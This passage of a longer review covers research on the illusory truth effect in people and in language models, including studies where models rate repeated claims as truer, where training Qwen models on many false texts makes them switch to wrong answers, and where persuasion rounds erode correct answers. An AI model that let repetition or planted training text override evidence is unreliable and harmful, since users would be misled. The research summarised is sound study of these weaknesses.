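That is consistent with a constant shift but doesn't establish one. Most of the interval lies above 50%, so the shift could be somewhat weaker for implausible claims. The analysis also averaged over people. A few participants presumably found even the strangest claims believable, and the small gains for the least plausible claims could have come from them. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook recommended measuring each person's belief in each statement beforehand.

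A finer scale can test the idea more directly, because it can record a change in belief too small to make someone answer "true". Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, took the 16 least plausible statements from the 2019 experiment and had 232 people rate their truth from −50, "definitely false", to 50, "definitely true". Each participant had already seen eight of the statements five times. New statements averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2, a reliable difference of 0.28 standard deviations. Even claims like "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" gained a little from repetition, though they remained very close to the bottom of the scale.

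Only 53% of the participants rated the repeated statements higher on average. Another 19% showed no difference, nearly all of them because they rated everything at or next to −50. The remaining 28% rated the repeated statements lower, by an average of 5.8 points. Lacassagne and colleagues see this as a sign that people differ in how prone they are to the effect. They may be right, but the 28% isn't enough evidence on its own. Each person rated only eight statements of each kind, so chance alone would lead some people to rate the repeated ones lower, and any group selected for doing so will have a negative average difference.

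Differences in plausibility can also make one type of claim seem more resistant to repetition than another. An earlier study found an effect about four times as large for trivia as for conspiracy theories, but its participants also found the conspiracy theories less believable to begin with. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) paired 36 conspiracy theories with 36 false trivia statements of almost equal plausibility. One pair matched the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone over land.

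Among 296 Americans, repetition raised the average rating of the conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale, and of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. These gains did not differ significantly in the planned test. A second analysis, of individual ratings, showed a slightly larger effect for trivia, and a third gave odds of only 1.7 to 1 in favour of no difference. Matching therefore removed much of the earlier gap, as expected from the scale argument, but the gain for trivia was still nearly twice the gain for conspiracy theories.

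### Separate steps or a single sum

The simulation also suggests a third answer to the question of order. In both tree models, each answer comes from knowledge, ease or a guess alone. In the simulation, what a person knows and how often they have read the statement both contribute to a single judgment, and neither has to come first. A 2018 study by Unkelbach and Greifeneder is consistent with this. Participants received advice on which statements were true, from an adviser described as 50% to 100% accurate. They followed the more accurate advisers more closely, but repetition increased their belief in the statements by about the same amount whichever adviser they had.

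Shechter and Klauer's first experiment doesn't rule this out. They found a smaller gain for implausible falsehoods, as a constant shift would produce near the bottom of a true-or-false scale. They rejected a model in which ease overrides knowledge but did not test one in which their effects add together. Fitting such a model to their data would be an obvious next step, especially since neither tree model fitted the second experiment well.

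Whichever model is right, repetition can make known falsehoods seem truer, as it did even for the implausible ones in Shechter and Klauer's first experiment. The size of the effect is less certain. The average of 0.37 standard deviations across all studies is little help, because Ye and colleagues did not compare studies by how much participants already knew. Standard deviations can also make the change sound larger than it is when nearly everyone gives almost the same rating. With the elephants and cheetahs, for example, 0.28 standard deviations amounts to 2.4 points on a 100-point scale.

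## Many repetitions, long delays and warnings

Most experiments on the illusory truth effect show people a statement once and then ask whether it is true. Ye and colleagues excluded studies that showed people a statement several times before they rated it, so their average effect of 0.37 standard deviations is for a single repetition. People may hear a slogan or a rumour dozens of times, and the shop's agent reads the supplier's limit about 250 times a year.

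### What each further repetition adds

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, used far more repetitions than usual. In their first experiment, 51 people read 50 obscure but true trivia statements, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days". Each statement appeared one, three, five, seven or nine times in random order, and people rated how interesting they found it each time. A week later they rated the truth of these statements and 50 new ones from 1 to 6. The second experiment had 57 participants, all aged 18 to 35, and showed statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times. The average truth ratings were:

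| Earlier showings | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Second experiment | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

People rated new statements as less true than every group of repeated ones, and the repeated groups differed much less from each other. In the first experiment, the only significant difference among the repeated groups was between one showing and nine. In the second, statements shown once scored lower than those shown more often, but 9, 18 and 27 showings led to similar ratings.

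Hassan and Barber predicted a logarithmic curve, in which each repetition adds less than the one before. To test this, they correlated each person's ratings with the number of showings and with its logarithm. The correlation with the logarithm was higher in both experiments, averaging 0.52 against 0.46 in the first and 0.56 against 0.47 in the second.

They published no equation, but a least-squares fit to the averages from the second experiment gives

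$$R(n) = 3.84 + 0.333\,\ln(n+1),$$

where $R$ is the truth rating and $n$ the number of earlier showings. (The first experiment gives almost the same curve, with 3.89 and 0.345.) Rating the statement involves reading it once more, so $n+1$ counts every encounter, and encounter number $k$ adds $0.333\,\ln\frac{k}{k-1}$ points. The second encounter therefore adds 0.23 points, the tenth 0.035 and the twentieth 0.017. Each doubling adds the same amount, so the ten encounters from the eleventh to the twentieth together add as much as the second did alone.

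The actual ratings rose faster at first than this logarithmic curve, then flattened more. In the second experiment, the first repetition added 0.62 points, well over twice what the equation predicts. Going from 9 showings to 27 added only 0.09, while the equation predicts 0.34. Hassan and Barber compared the logarithmic curve only with a straight line, and a curve that levels off might fit better than either. They also suspect that repetitions beyond the ninth have little practical value.

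The choice of curve greatly affects the predicted rating after many repetitions. By the equation, a person would rate a statement at about 5.7 out of 6 on the 250th encounter, but if ratings level off, as they seem to, it would stay near 4.9. Neither number applies to the shop's agent, because its readings don't accumulate across separate windows.

In an older experiment by Arkes, Boehm and Xu, people rated statements in six sessions, and after the second session the ratings did not rise significantly from one session to the next. This seemed to show that only the first repetition matters, but Hassan and Barber argue that the later increases are just too small to detect one at a time. Their own table supports this up to about nine showings.

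Repetition can also backfire when people notice a motive behind it. Koch and Zerback put the claim that microcredits reduced poverty into a newspaper interview one, three, five or seven times. Repeating the claim made it more believable, but it also made readers suspect the speaker was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief. Trivia statements give readers no such reason for suspicion, so Hassan and Barber's curve may overstate how much repetition helps advertisers. In the mere exposure effect, liking rises up to about 62 repetitions and then falls. If belief has a similar turning point, 27 showings would be too few to find it.

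Greater belief does not always change what people intend to do. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* describes an experiment in which people who had seen false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than people who had seen them once did. The average ratings were 2.56 and 2.18, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. The extra exposures had no corresponding effect on people's intentions to get vaccinated.

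### How much is left after a month

Henderson and colleagues measured the effect in the same people over a month, using a design and analysis fixed in advance. Their 567 participants first sorted 64 trivia statements into topics such as geography or sports. They then rated the truth of 32 statements, half of them new, and rated another 32 after a day, a week and a month. Each test used a different quarter of the original statements, so nobody rated the same one twice.

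Repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones on a seven-point scale in the immediate test. The gap was 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month, when it was about a fifth of its original size but still statistically significant. Ratings of new statements stayed close to 4.1, so the gap shrank only because ratings of repeated statements fell.

This contradicts the earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, which found no relation between the delay and the effect's size. Ye and colleagues found no steady decline either. The average effect in their meta-analysis was 0.46 standard deviations with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. But both meta-analyses mostly compared delays across studies that also used different statements and tasks. Henderson and colleagues held these constant, so their evidence is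 better.

Hassan and Barber also seem to have overestimated the effect of the first showing. They found that a single showing raised ratings by 0.51 and 0.62 points a week later, whereas Henderson and colleagues found a rise of 0.27 on a slightly longer scale with about ten times as many people. Only a third of the 153 people who agreed to take part in Hassan and Barber's first experiment were in the final analysis.

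The timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that people discount ease of processing when they can see where it comes from. Discounting should be easiest a few minutes after the first reading, when people can still remember the statement from the previous list, but that is when repetition had its largest effect. The results also count against the view that repetition works because people forget the source and assume that they learned the claim somewhere more reliable. If so, the effect should have grown over the month.

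### Repetition and confidence

A person can rate a statement as truer without being more confident in that rating. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, measured perceived truth and confidence separately in three data sets with a total of 247 German students. The students sorted a list of obscure statements into categories. Ten minutes later, they judged repeated and new statements as true or false and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. A week later, they did the same with other statements.

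After ten minutes, repetition raised confidence by 0.62 to 0.75 points, depending on the data set. After a week, the gain was 0.15 to 0.30 points.

At the ten-minute test, students were also more confident when they called a repeated statement false. The gain for these answers was 0.23 to 0.41 points, at most about half the gain for "true" answers. So repetition partly makes people surer of whatever answer they give. Stump and colleagues worry that repeating a correction to someone who rejects it could harden the rejection. But the statements tested were trivia chosen to leave people undecided, which is a very different case, and the gain for "false" answers had disappeared a week later.

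Saniz Balderrama, Eskenazi and Oğuz Taşbaş (2024), in *The Effects of Repetition on Truth Judgments and Confidence*, used a video instead of trivia, so they knew what participants had seen. After the video, people judged statements about it that had appeared zero, one or four times. Repetition raised both truth judgments and confidence for true statements, only confidence for false ones, and only truth judgments for statements that the video could not settle.

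As in Heidelberg, students became surer of their "false" answers to false statements. The result for unknowable statements is harder to reconcile with Heidelberg's, because obscure trivia is close to unknowable and students there became more confident in their judgments about it. Perhaps people who have just watched a video can tell that it didn't contain the answer, which keeps their confidence down. The results come from a short conference abstract without effect sizes, so they can't settle the matter.

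### Judging truth on the first reading

The most effective known protection is to have people judge a statement's truth when they first read it. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, found in four experiments that this removed the later effect of repetition for claims that people had the knowledge to reject. It did not help with obscure falsehoods. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example "The twenty-first U.S. president was Garfield". (It was Arthur.)

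Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tried the same thing with advertising claims. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 statements about products from invented brands. Labels marked some as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. After about a minute of arithmetic, they rated the truth of these statements and 60 new ones. Repetition raised the ratings and accounted for 23% of the variation that the other factors didn't explain (partial eta squared = 0.23).

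The second experiment, with 519 new participants, differed only in that people also rated the truth of each statement on the first reading. Repeated and new statements then received about the same truth ratings (partial eta squared below 0.01). GPT-3's later ratings also showed no boost from repetition when it had rated a statement's truth the first time.

The brands in Bell and colleagues' study didn't exist, so participants had no more to go on than people reading about President Garfield. Yet the first judgment protected them. Bell and colleagues suggest that people mentally tag a statement as "true" or "false" when they judge it, and later use the tag instead of the feeling of ease. Tags fade, which would explain why the protection wears off within days.

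Tags can't fully explain this result, though. On the first reading, participants trusted the advertising claims less than the others, with a partial eta squared of 0.06. If they had recalled every verdict, this difference should have been just as large in the later test, but it shrank to 0.01. They must have forgotten many of their verdicts, yet the effect of repetition was gone. Bell and colleagues think that recalling a verdict occasionally may be enough to make people stop relying on how easy a claim is to process.

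The protection also doesn't correct an initial misjudgment. Someone who rates a false claim 5 for truth on both the first and second readings shows no illusory truth effect, but is as wrong as before.

Asking people other questions when they first see a claim may partly protect them. According to *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, repeating news headlines had a larger effect when people had first rated how funny the headlines were than when they had first rated how willing they were to share them. People may think about whether a headline is true when deciding whether to share it, but they have little reason to when judging how funny it is.

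Judging truth first could be most useful to people who read false claims for a living. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports that repetition sways these moderators too, and that thinking about accuracy from the start helps them resist it. The paper also includes surveys of the general public in India and the Philippines. Without an accuracy prompt, people rated repeated false headlines as more accurate than new ones, by 4.4% in India and 7.0% in the Philippines.

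### Why warnings do less

The evidence that warnings reduce the illusory truth effect is weak. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations when experimenters warned people before the first reading that some statements might be false, and 0.44 when they did not. The difference was not significant after adjusting for other features of the studies. A warning just before the truth ratings made almost no difference, with averages of 0.38 and 0.37.

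Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) substantially reduced the effect by warning people that many of the statements were false, but only when the warning came with the instructions for the first reading. Ye and colleagues suggest that their average does not show this because many of the studies with warnings also asked people to judge truth at the start, and a warning adds little when people are already doing that.

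If Jalbert and colleagues are right, laboratory experiments may understate the effect in daily life, where false claims come without a warning. Of the meta-analysis results for which the instructions were clear, 163 came from experiments with an early warning and 41 from experiments without one.

If ease of processing causes the effect, it makes sense that judging a statement on first reading reduces the effect more than a warning does. Either way, the statement is easier to read the second time. But a person who has judged it can rely on that judgment, or on the facts that came to mind while making it. A warned person knows that some statements are false, but not which ones. The warning might make them more sceptical of every statement, but if the ratings of old and new statements both drop by half a point, the gap between them stays the same.

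As a rough model, let $g$ be the gap that ease produces when people have nothing else to go on, and $r$ the probability that they recall their verdict and ignore ease. The remaining gap is $(1-r)g$. To match Ye and colleagues' averages (0.42 to 0.47 without a first judgment, 0.10 with one), $r$ would have to be nearly 80%. That seems high, given how little of the distrust of advertising lasted even a minute. Besides remembering some verdicts, people probably also change how they judge the statements, as Bell and colleagues propose.

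Another kind of warning describes the illusory truth effect itself and asks people to resist it. *Unveiling the truth* reports two experiments with such warnings. In the first, the researchers told people to consider whether they had already seen each statement, but this did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, they added reminders and questions to check that people had understood, and the effect became smaller but did not disappear.

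Such a warning is hard to follow. A sentence may be easy to read because it is short, because it fits what the reader knows or because the reader saw it on the last list, and the reader has to work out how much of the ease to ignore. People also tend to think they don't need to do this. Mattavelli, Bena and colleagues (2023), in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, report that people expect repetition to influence people less than it does, especially themselves.

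### Being told that a statement was repeated

Warnings are based on the assumption that people would discount repetition if they were aware of it. Experiments on instructed repetition by Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach suggest that awareness can have the opposite effect.

In the first experiment, one group read 20 statements for two and a half seconds each, then rated the truth of those and 20 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The other group skipped the reading. The researchers told them about a made-up earlier experiment, and a label above each statement showed whether it had been present or absent in the first part of that experiment. They had to rate the statements as they would have if they had taken part.

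In the first experiment, with 135 participants, real repetition had an effect of 0.49 standard deviations, and the description alone had an effect of 0.05, which was not significant. In the second, with 333 participants, the effects were 0.38 for real repetition and 0.26 for the description, both significant. Combining the two experiments gives 0.42 for real repetition and 0.18 for the description.

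One could object to the second figure because people were only guessing how others would answer. Mattavelli and colleagues added a third experiment for the published version in which people gave their own judgments, and the description still had a detectable effect. A note saying that a claim was confirmed many times could affect an agent in the same way.

Mattavelli and colleagues also asked people afterwards which statements had been repeated. When people got this wrong, the effect reversed. They had rated new statements they took for repeats as truer than repeated statements they took for new. This may mean that believing a statement is a repeat is enough to make it seem truer. But the question came after the truth ratings, so people who had forgotten may have guessed that the statements they had found convincing were repeats.

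The second experiment also included a third group, who read the statements in the usual way and then saw the line showing whether each one had been present. The line gave them good reason to discount the repetition, because it showed where they had seen a statement before. Repetition had an effect of 0.43 standard deviations in this group and 0.38 without the line, but the difference was not significant.

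## The same experiment run on language models

Griffin and colleagues ran the first test of the illusory truth effect on a language model. They gave the same task to 1,000 people and to 1,000 participants simulated by text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. They wanted to know whether a model could stand in for people in research on influence, much as mice do in research on drugs.

The researchers wrote about 200 statements and kept 100 that varied widely in how true, interesting, cheerful and important they seemed. Some were plainly false, like "Spiders have exactly six legs", and some were obscure, like "Harrison and Harrison Ltd make pipe organs". Each participant rated 32 statements and then another 32, including 16 from the first list. They rated each statement from 1 to 6 on one attribute: truth, interest, sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful) or importance. The 16 repeated statements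 covered every pairing of a first attribute with a second, so a participant might rate one statement for interest and later for truth, and another for truth both times. The extra attributes control for mere exposure.

### A prompt that works like a note

The researchers opened the second round's prompt with a recap of GPT-3's first ratings, in lines such as "Earlier you rated the interest of 'Most frogs are green'", followed by the rating. They had considered pasting in the whole first exchange, but GPT-3 rated long lists reliably only if it copied out each statement as it went. The pasted exchange would therefore have included every old statement twice before the test and made the prompt very long.

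Such a line is very similar to one in an agent's notes file, because it records something the model did earlier and can't remember. GPT-3 would have processed the line the same way if the researchers had made up the rating.

Unlike the shop's note, which is some evidence for the supplier's limit, a recap that calls a sentence about frogs "quite uninteresting" gives no reason to think the sentence is true. If GPT-3 rates the sentence as truer anyway, its rating has risen without new evidence.

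### How far the ratings moved

Let $r$ be a statement's average rating when it is new, and $r'$ its average rating when participants have met it before. Griffin and colleagues fitted the line

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt} \times (r - 3.5),$$

where 3.5 is the middle of the scale. The offset is the rise for a statement that starts in the middle. The tilt measures how the rise depends on the starting point, and a negative tilt means that statements which already seemed true gain less.

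When the first rating was of something other than truth, people's later truth ratings had an offset of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.39) and a tilt of −0.15. GPT-3's had an offset of 0.54 (0.22 to 0.95) and a tilt of −0.18.

GPT-3 gave the statement "The Ohio Penguins are a baseball team" an average rating of 1.6 when it was new, so the line predicts a rating of 1.6 + 0.54 + 0.34, or about 2.5, when it is repeated. For people, the predicted rise is from 3.7 to about 3.9. GPT-3's predicted gain is larger partly because it started lower. If it had also started at 3.7, it would have gained only 0.5. The line fails at the top of the scale. GPT-3 rated the claim that spiders have six legs 6.0 on average when it was new, and the line predicts 6.09 when it is repeated, which is above the maximum rating of 6.

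GPT-3's offset is twice as large as people's, but the two intervals overlap, so GPT-3 may not have been more susceptible. Its interval is wide because its gain varied a lot from statement to statement, while people's gains were fairly steady. Because of this variation, Griffin and colleagues say they can't be fully confident that another team's statements would give the same result. They had tried drawing sentences at random from Wikipedia, but found them too similar to one another.

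Repetition had no significant effect on ratings of interest, sentiment or importance in either people or GPT-3. The largest change was a drop of 0.20 in GPT-3's interest ratings. An illusory truth effect should produce this pattern, which is hard to explain by a general habit of giving familiar statements higher ratings.

The effect on truth ratings also disappeared when the first rating had been about truth, with an offset of −0.07 for people and 0.00 for GPT-3. The result for people matches other evidence that an early judgment protects them. GPT-3, however, could have copied its earlier truth rating, which the recap showed beside the statement. The interval for GPT-3 also runs from −0.36 to 0.44, so a moderate boost remains possible.

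If copying is the explanation, an agent might benefit from recording how sure it is whenever it writes a note. With a note like "Limit is 100 a day, probably, from a quick read of one email", the agent would have a rating to copy in later context windows. That could stop its confidence from rising, though it would also preserve a first rating that was too high.

### Why a model would rate repeated statements as truer

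Griffin and colleagues offer several compatible explanations. One is mechanical and resembles processing fluency. The network's internal activity probably differs when it processes a statement that is already in the context window, and this difference could push it towards "true". Another is that the model imitates its training text. If people often treat familiar claims as true, their writing will show it, and a model that predicts such writing well will do the same. Learning to imitate this writing could also explain why the internal mechanism exists. The model may even have learned the pattern by accident, from a regularity that isn't really in the text.

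The ratings can't decide between these. That would take a look inside the network, or a second model trained on altered text.

GPT-3 may also have been reproducing a published finding. Its training text probably included psychology papers on the illusory truth effect, and a model trained on them could produce the expected result without a general tendency to treat repeated claims as true. The results for the other attributes are slight evidence against this, since earlier experiments on the effect had not tested all four attributes in every combination. But those were null results, which a model would also produce if it had learned only that repetition affects truth ratings.

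### Five feeds and one repeated post

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, from September 2026, tested four newer models with the same 100 statements. The University of Zurich researchers wanted to know whether models that play people in simulated social networks share this human bias.

The researchers told the model to act as a Twitter/X user. It saw five feeds of four posts each, and could reshare a post, comment on it or leave it alone. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. Then, in the same context window, the model rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers did this for each statement and attribute with ten different sets of surrounding posts, and ran each set three times. They also ran three of the models at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). In total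 they collected 336,000 ratings.

The repeated statements' ratings differed from those of unseen ones by these amounts:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

All the differences are statistically significant except GPT-5-nano's for truth and importance.

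The gains of about one point for Gemma and Qwen are large but roughly comparable to those seen in people. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, five showings raised people's truth ratings by about 0.7 points, even after a week.

GPT-5-nano's null result is quite precise. For a statement that starts in the middle of the scale, its truth rating changed by −0.06, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.02, which excludes gains close to those of Gemma and Qwen. The model did rate repeated posts as less interesting.

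### Is Qwen's result only mere exposure?

The researchers conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose more than any of its other ratings. Qwen's importance ratings rose 0.17 points more than its truth ratings, so they conclude that it shows a mere exposure effect, a general tendency to rate familiar statements higher.

But Qwen's truth ratings rose as much as Gemma's, so the label depends on how the other ratings changed, mostly those for importance. Qwen's gains were uneven too, with truth ratings rising 0.48 points more than interest ratings and 0.63 points more than sentiment ratings.

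Subtracting the average gain on the other three attributes from the gain on truth roughly isolates the part specific to truth. This leaves 0.51 points for Gemma, 0.31 for Qwen, 0.29 for Llama and 0.07 for GPT-5-nano. On this measure, Qwen has about as much of a truth effect as Llama, which the researchers do credit with a small one. A point of cheerfulness isn't equivalent to a point of truth, so these figures mean little individually. The same objection applies to the rule that truth must gain more than the other attributes.

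The comparison for Gemma also depends on where its ratings started. The researchers fitted the same kind of line as Griffin and colleagues, with 4 as the midpoint. At the higher temperature, Gemma's offset was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance, so for statements that started at the midpoint, its importance ratings rose about as much as its truth ratings. Qwen's offsets were 0.91 for truth and 1.00 for importance.

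Gemma's average gain was smaller for importance than for truth, mainly because it had already rated the new statements fairly important, at 4.5 on average, and the tilt for importance was a steep −0.55. The line then predicts a gain of 0.88 − 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.6. For truth, the new statements averaged 3.8 and the tilt was −0.37, so the predicted gain is 0.87 + 0.37 × 0.2, or about 0.94. Gemma's starting ratings therefore explain most of the difference that led to its label. At the lower temperature, truth was slightly ahead, 0.92 to 0.82, but the intervals overlapped widely.

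Importance is also a doubtful control here. Many people are presumably sharing a post that turns up in five feeds in a row, which is a reason to call it important. Believing a statement can make it seem more important too. One of the statements is "Vitamin C is a potent treatment for pancreatic cancer", which matters far more if it is true, so a model that came to believe it would have good reason to raise both its truth and importance ratings. Interest and sentiment seem less open to this problem, and Qwen's truth ratings gained clearly more than its ratings for either.

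The best evidence for the researchers' interpretation comes from ten opinions, such as "Bob Dylan is not a good singer". Repetition raised Qwen's truth ratings of these by 0.50 points, as we would expect if Qwen had a general preference for familiar sentences. It didn't significantly change Gemma's ratings.

Initial ratings could also explain some of this. For a statement already rated 6.4, Gemma's line predicts almost no gain, while Qwen's predicts a gain of nearly 0.4. The ten opinions include "Slavery is evil" and "It's better to be safe than sorry", which models may well rate that high from the start. Ten statements are also too few to tell whether a difference comes from the kind of statement or from a few unusual sentences.

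Both models' ratings seem to rise in general, with an extra rise for truth that is probably larger in Gemma. Calling the effect genuine in one model and mere exposure in the other overstates the difference between them. The distinction helps in working out the cause, because a model that gives higher numbers to everything familiar may not believe any of it more. It matters less for predicting what an agent will do. If the shop's agent rates the supplier's limit as both truer and more important after several mentions, it will plan around that limit.

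### Other things that moved the ratings

Ratings depended about as much on the 15 posts surrounding the repeated one as on the statement itself. Differences between statements accounted for 24% of the variation in ratings, and differences between sets of posts for 25%. Repetition, attribute and model together accounted for only 6%. Among the three open models, switching to another set of posts typically moved a rating by about a point, as much as five repetitions did for Gemma and Qwen. The experiment can't show which features of the surrounding posts were responsible. If agents respond similarly, an agent's trust in a line of its notes may depend as much on the rest of the file as on the line itself.

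The study is smaller than its number of ratings suggests. Runs with the same feeds gave nearly identical ratings, so the second and third runs added little information. Counting each set of three runs as one would divide the test statistics by up to $\sqrt{3}$. Gemma's and Qwen's gains would still be clearly significant, but the statistic for Llama's truth gain would fall from 3.5 to about 2, a borderline value. A separate analysis that treats each statement as a single data point still finds a gain for Llama in the middle of the scale, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.50 at the lower temperature. Llama's truth effect is probably real, but it is small and its size is uncertain.

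The model also had to reshare or comment on at least one post per feed, and it could choose the repeated one. In a sample conversation, the repeated claim was that a small number of women have tetrachromatic vision and so see more colours. The model ignored it in the first three feeds, reshared it in the last two and then rated it 5, "possibly true". It may have given that rating because it had read the claim five times, or to be consistent with having endorsed it twice. To find out which, the researchers would have to assign the sharing at random. Comparing runs with and without a reshare wouldn't be enough, because models may share what they already believe.

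Some ratings may also be guesses about what a social media user would think, because the instruction to act as one was still in the context window when the rating began. GPT-5-nano sometimes kept commenting instead of rating. A version of Mistral did this so persistently that the researchers dropped it after a pilot, along with two other models whose output was hard to use. The four remaining models are the ones that could follow the change of task, and they may respond to repetition differently from the dropped models.

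All this makes it hard to say why the clean result from GPT-3 didn't recur in every model. The researchers attribute the differences to how each model was trained. That is plausible for the differences among the four new models, since they all did the same task. But GPT-3 did a different task, a recap with one earlier mention rather than a role-play with five. Running the newer models on Griffin and colleagues' original prompt would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. It would also be cheap, since the original GPT-3 data cost about $200.

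### Repetition during training

Griffin and colleagues also considered training GPT-3 further on the statements, so that the exposure would change its weights. They decided this would be more like testing people on facts they had learned at school.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, ran this kind of experiment on Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They chose 52 facts, many from the same general knowledge norms that psychologists use, and gave each a plausible false alternative. They then trained the models on many short texts that stated either the true answer or the false one, in styles ranging from encyclopedia entries to forum posts.

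When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The largest model reached about 64%, so being larger did not help. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched from true answers to false ones. For example, one model's answer to what hockey players hit changed from a puck, which is correct, to a ball. The switches tended to be sudden, after long stretches of training in which the model's preference barely changed.

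This is a much stronger treatment than the one in the psychology experiments. The texts asserted the false answers, and the training rewarded the model for predicting them, so the model was learning a new answer as well as seeing a repeated sentence. This would affect the shop's agent only if someone trained the model on the agent's notes, but then the effects of repeated readings could accumulate.

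### Larger and newer models

None of the four models in the feed experiment is large, and the researchers say that larger models and reasoning models might behave differently. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama and Qwen models with about 70 billion weights on several kinds of human bias, but not on the effect of repetition. That effect would belong in the group of biases where the form of information matters more than its content, but for that group the researchers measured the effect of the order in which options appear.

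The nearest evidence on larger models comes from a test of seven models in long conversations where someone kept repeating false statements, which Kelley describes in *Study*, a University of Arizona news article. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics.

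Given the result for obscure topics, GPT-5-nano's resistance to repeated trivia may not extend to its own notes. The model can use what it learned in training to reject a repeated false claim about how many legs a spider has, but its only information about a small shop's supplier is in its context window.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, spent up to four rounds trying to persuade six models to abandon answers they had got right. After each round they asked the question again, without adding the question or the reply to the conversation, and recorded whether the model still preferred the right answer. Averaged over three sets of questions, GPT-4o-mini kept 72% of its right answers, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights kept 49%, and the 72-billion-weight version kept only 33%.

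Larger models aren't reliably harder to persuade, but how size affects their response to repetition alone is still unknown. The main scores average over appeals based on repetition, logic, credibility and emotion. The gap between the two Qwen models also comes largely from questions about whether a post is hateful, where the smaller model resisted persuasion on 61% and the larger on 20%. On general knowledge questions, the larger model did slightly better, at 61% against 58%.

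A plain instruction helped some of these models. Huang and colleagues told them to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments" and tested them on questions where models had previously been persuaded to give wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 60% to 95% and the larger Qwen's from 33% to 60%, but the smaller Qwen's rose only from 39% to 42%. Warnings have helped people much less. The instruction may work because the models could already answer correctly and only had to keep their answers. If so, it wouldn't help an agent whose only source is a mistaken note.

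## Copies of one report counted as several

Repetition is sometimes good evidence. If three employees phone the supplier separately and each hears that the limit is 100 orders a day, the shop's agent should be more confident of the limit than after one call. It should not gain confidence if only one employee phones and the other two forward that employee's message. The agent double counts if it treats the forwarded messages as separate calls.

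A verbatim copy adds no evidence, just as a second reading of the same note adds none. Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent, though. Two employees who read the same email both inherit any mistake in it, but each can also misread it in their own way. For such cases, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a formula that they credit to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. Suppose that the errors in $k$ reports follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the errors of any two reports have a correlation of $\rho$. Together the reports are then worth

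$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. If one report has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ independent reports has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, because their errors partly cancel. Correlated errors cancel less, so the average of $k$ reports whose errors have pairwise correlation $\rho$ has a variance of $\sigma^2[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

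Five reports therefore count as 5 independent ones when the correlation $\rho$ is 0, 1.67 when it is 0.5, and 1 when it is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand reports count as slightly less than two. The agent's note justified odds of 9 to 1 that the limit was real. Five such reports that all agree would justify odds of about 59,000 to 1 if they were independent, 39 to 1 at a correlation of 0.5, and 9 to 1 if they were copies.

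### Three reprints of a false story

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* reports that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. A model that reads the news to learn what is true will therefore read many claims in copied articles.

The experiment used 320 claims, 80 of each of four kinds: falsehoods about well-known facts, genuine updates to such facts, false statements about invented people, and true statements about invented people. Four models judged whether each claim was true. The researchers ran two small models themselves, Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) and phi4 (14 billion). The other two were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

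The 80 false statements about invented people are the most useful here, because the models had nothing to go on except the reports. Without a report they accepted almost none. With reports, they accepted these shares as true:

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
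| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies and a note that they share a source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
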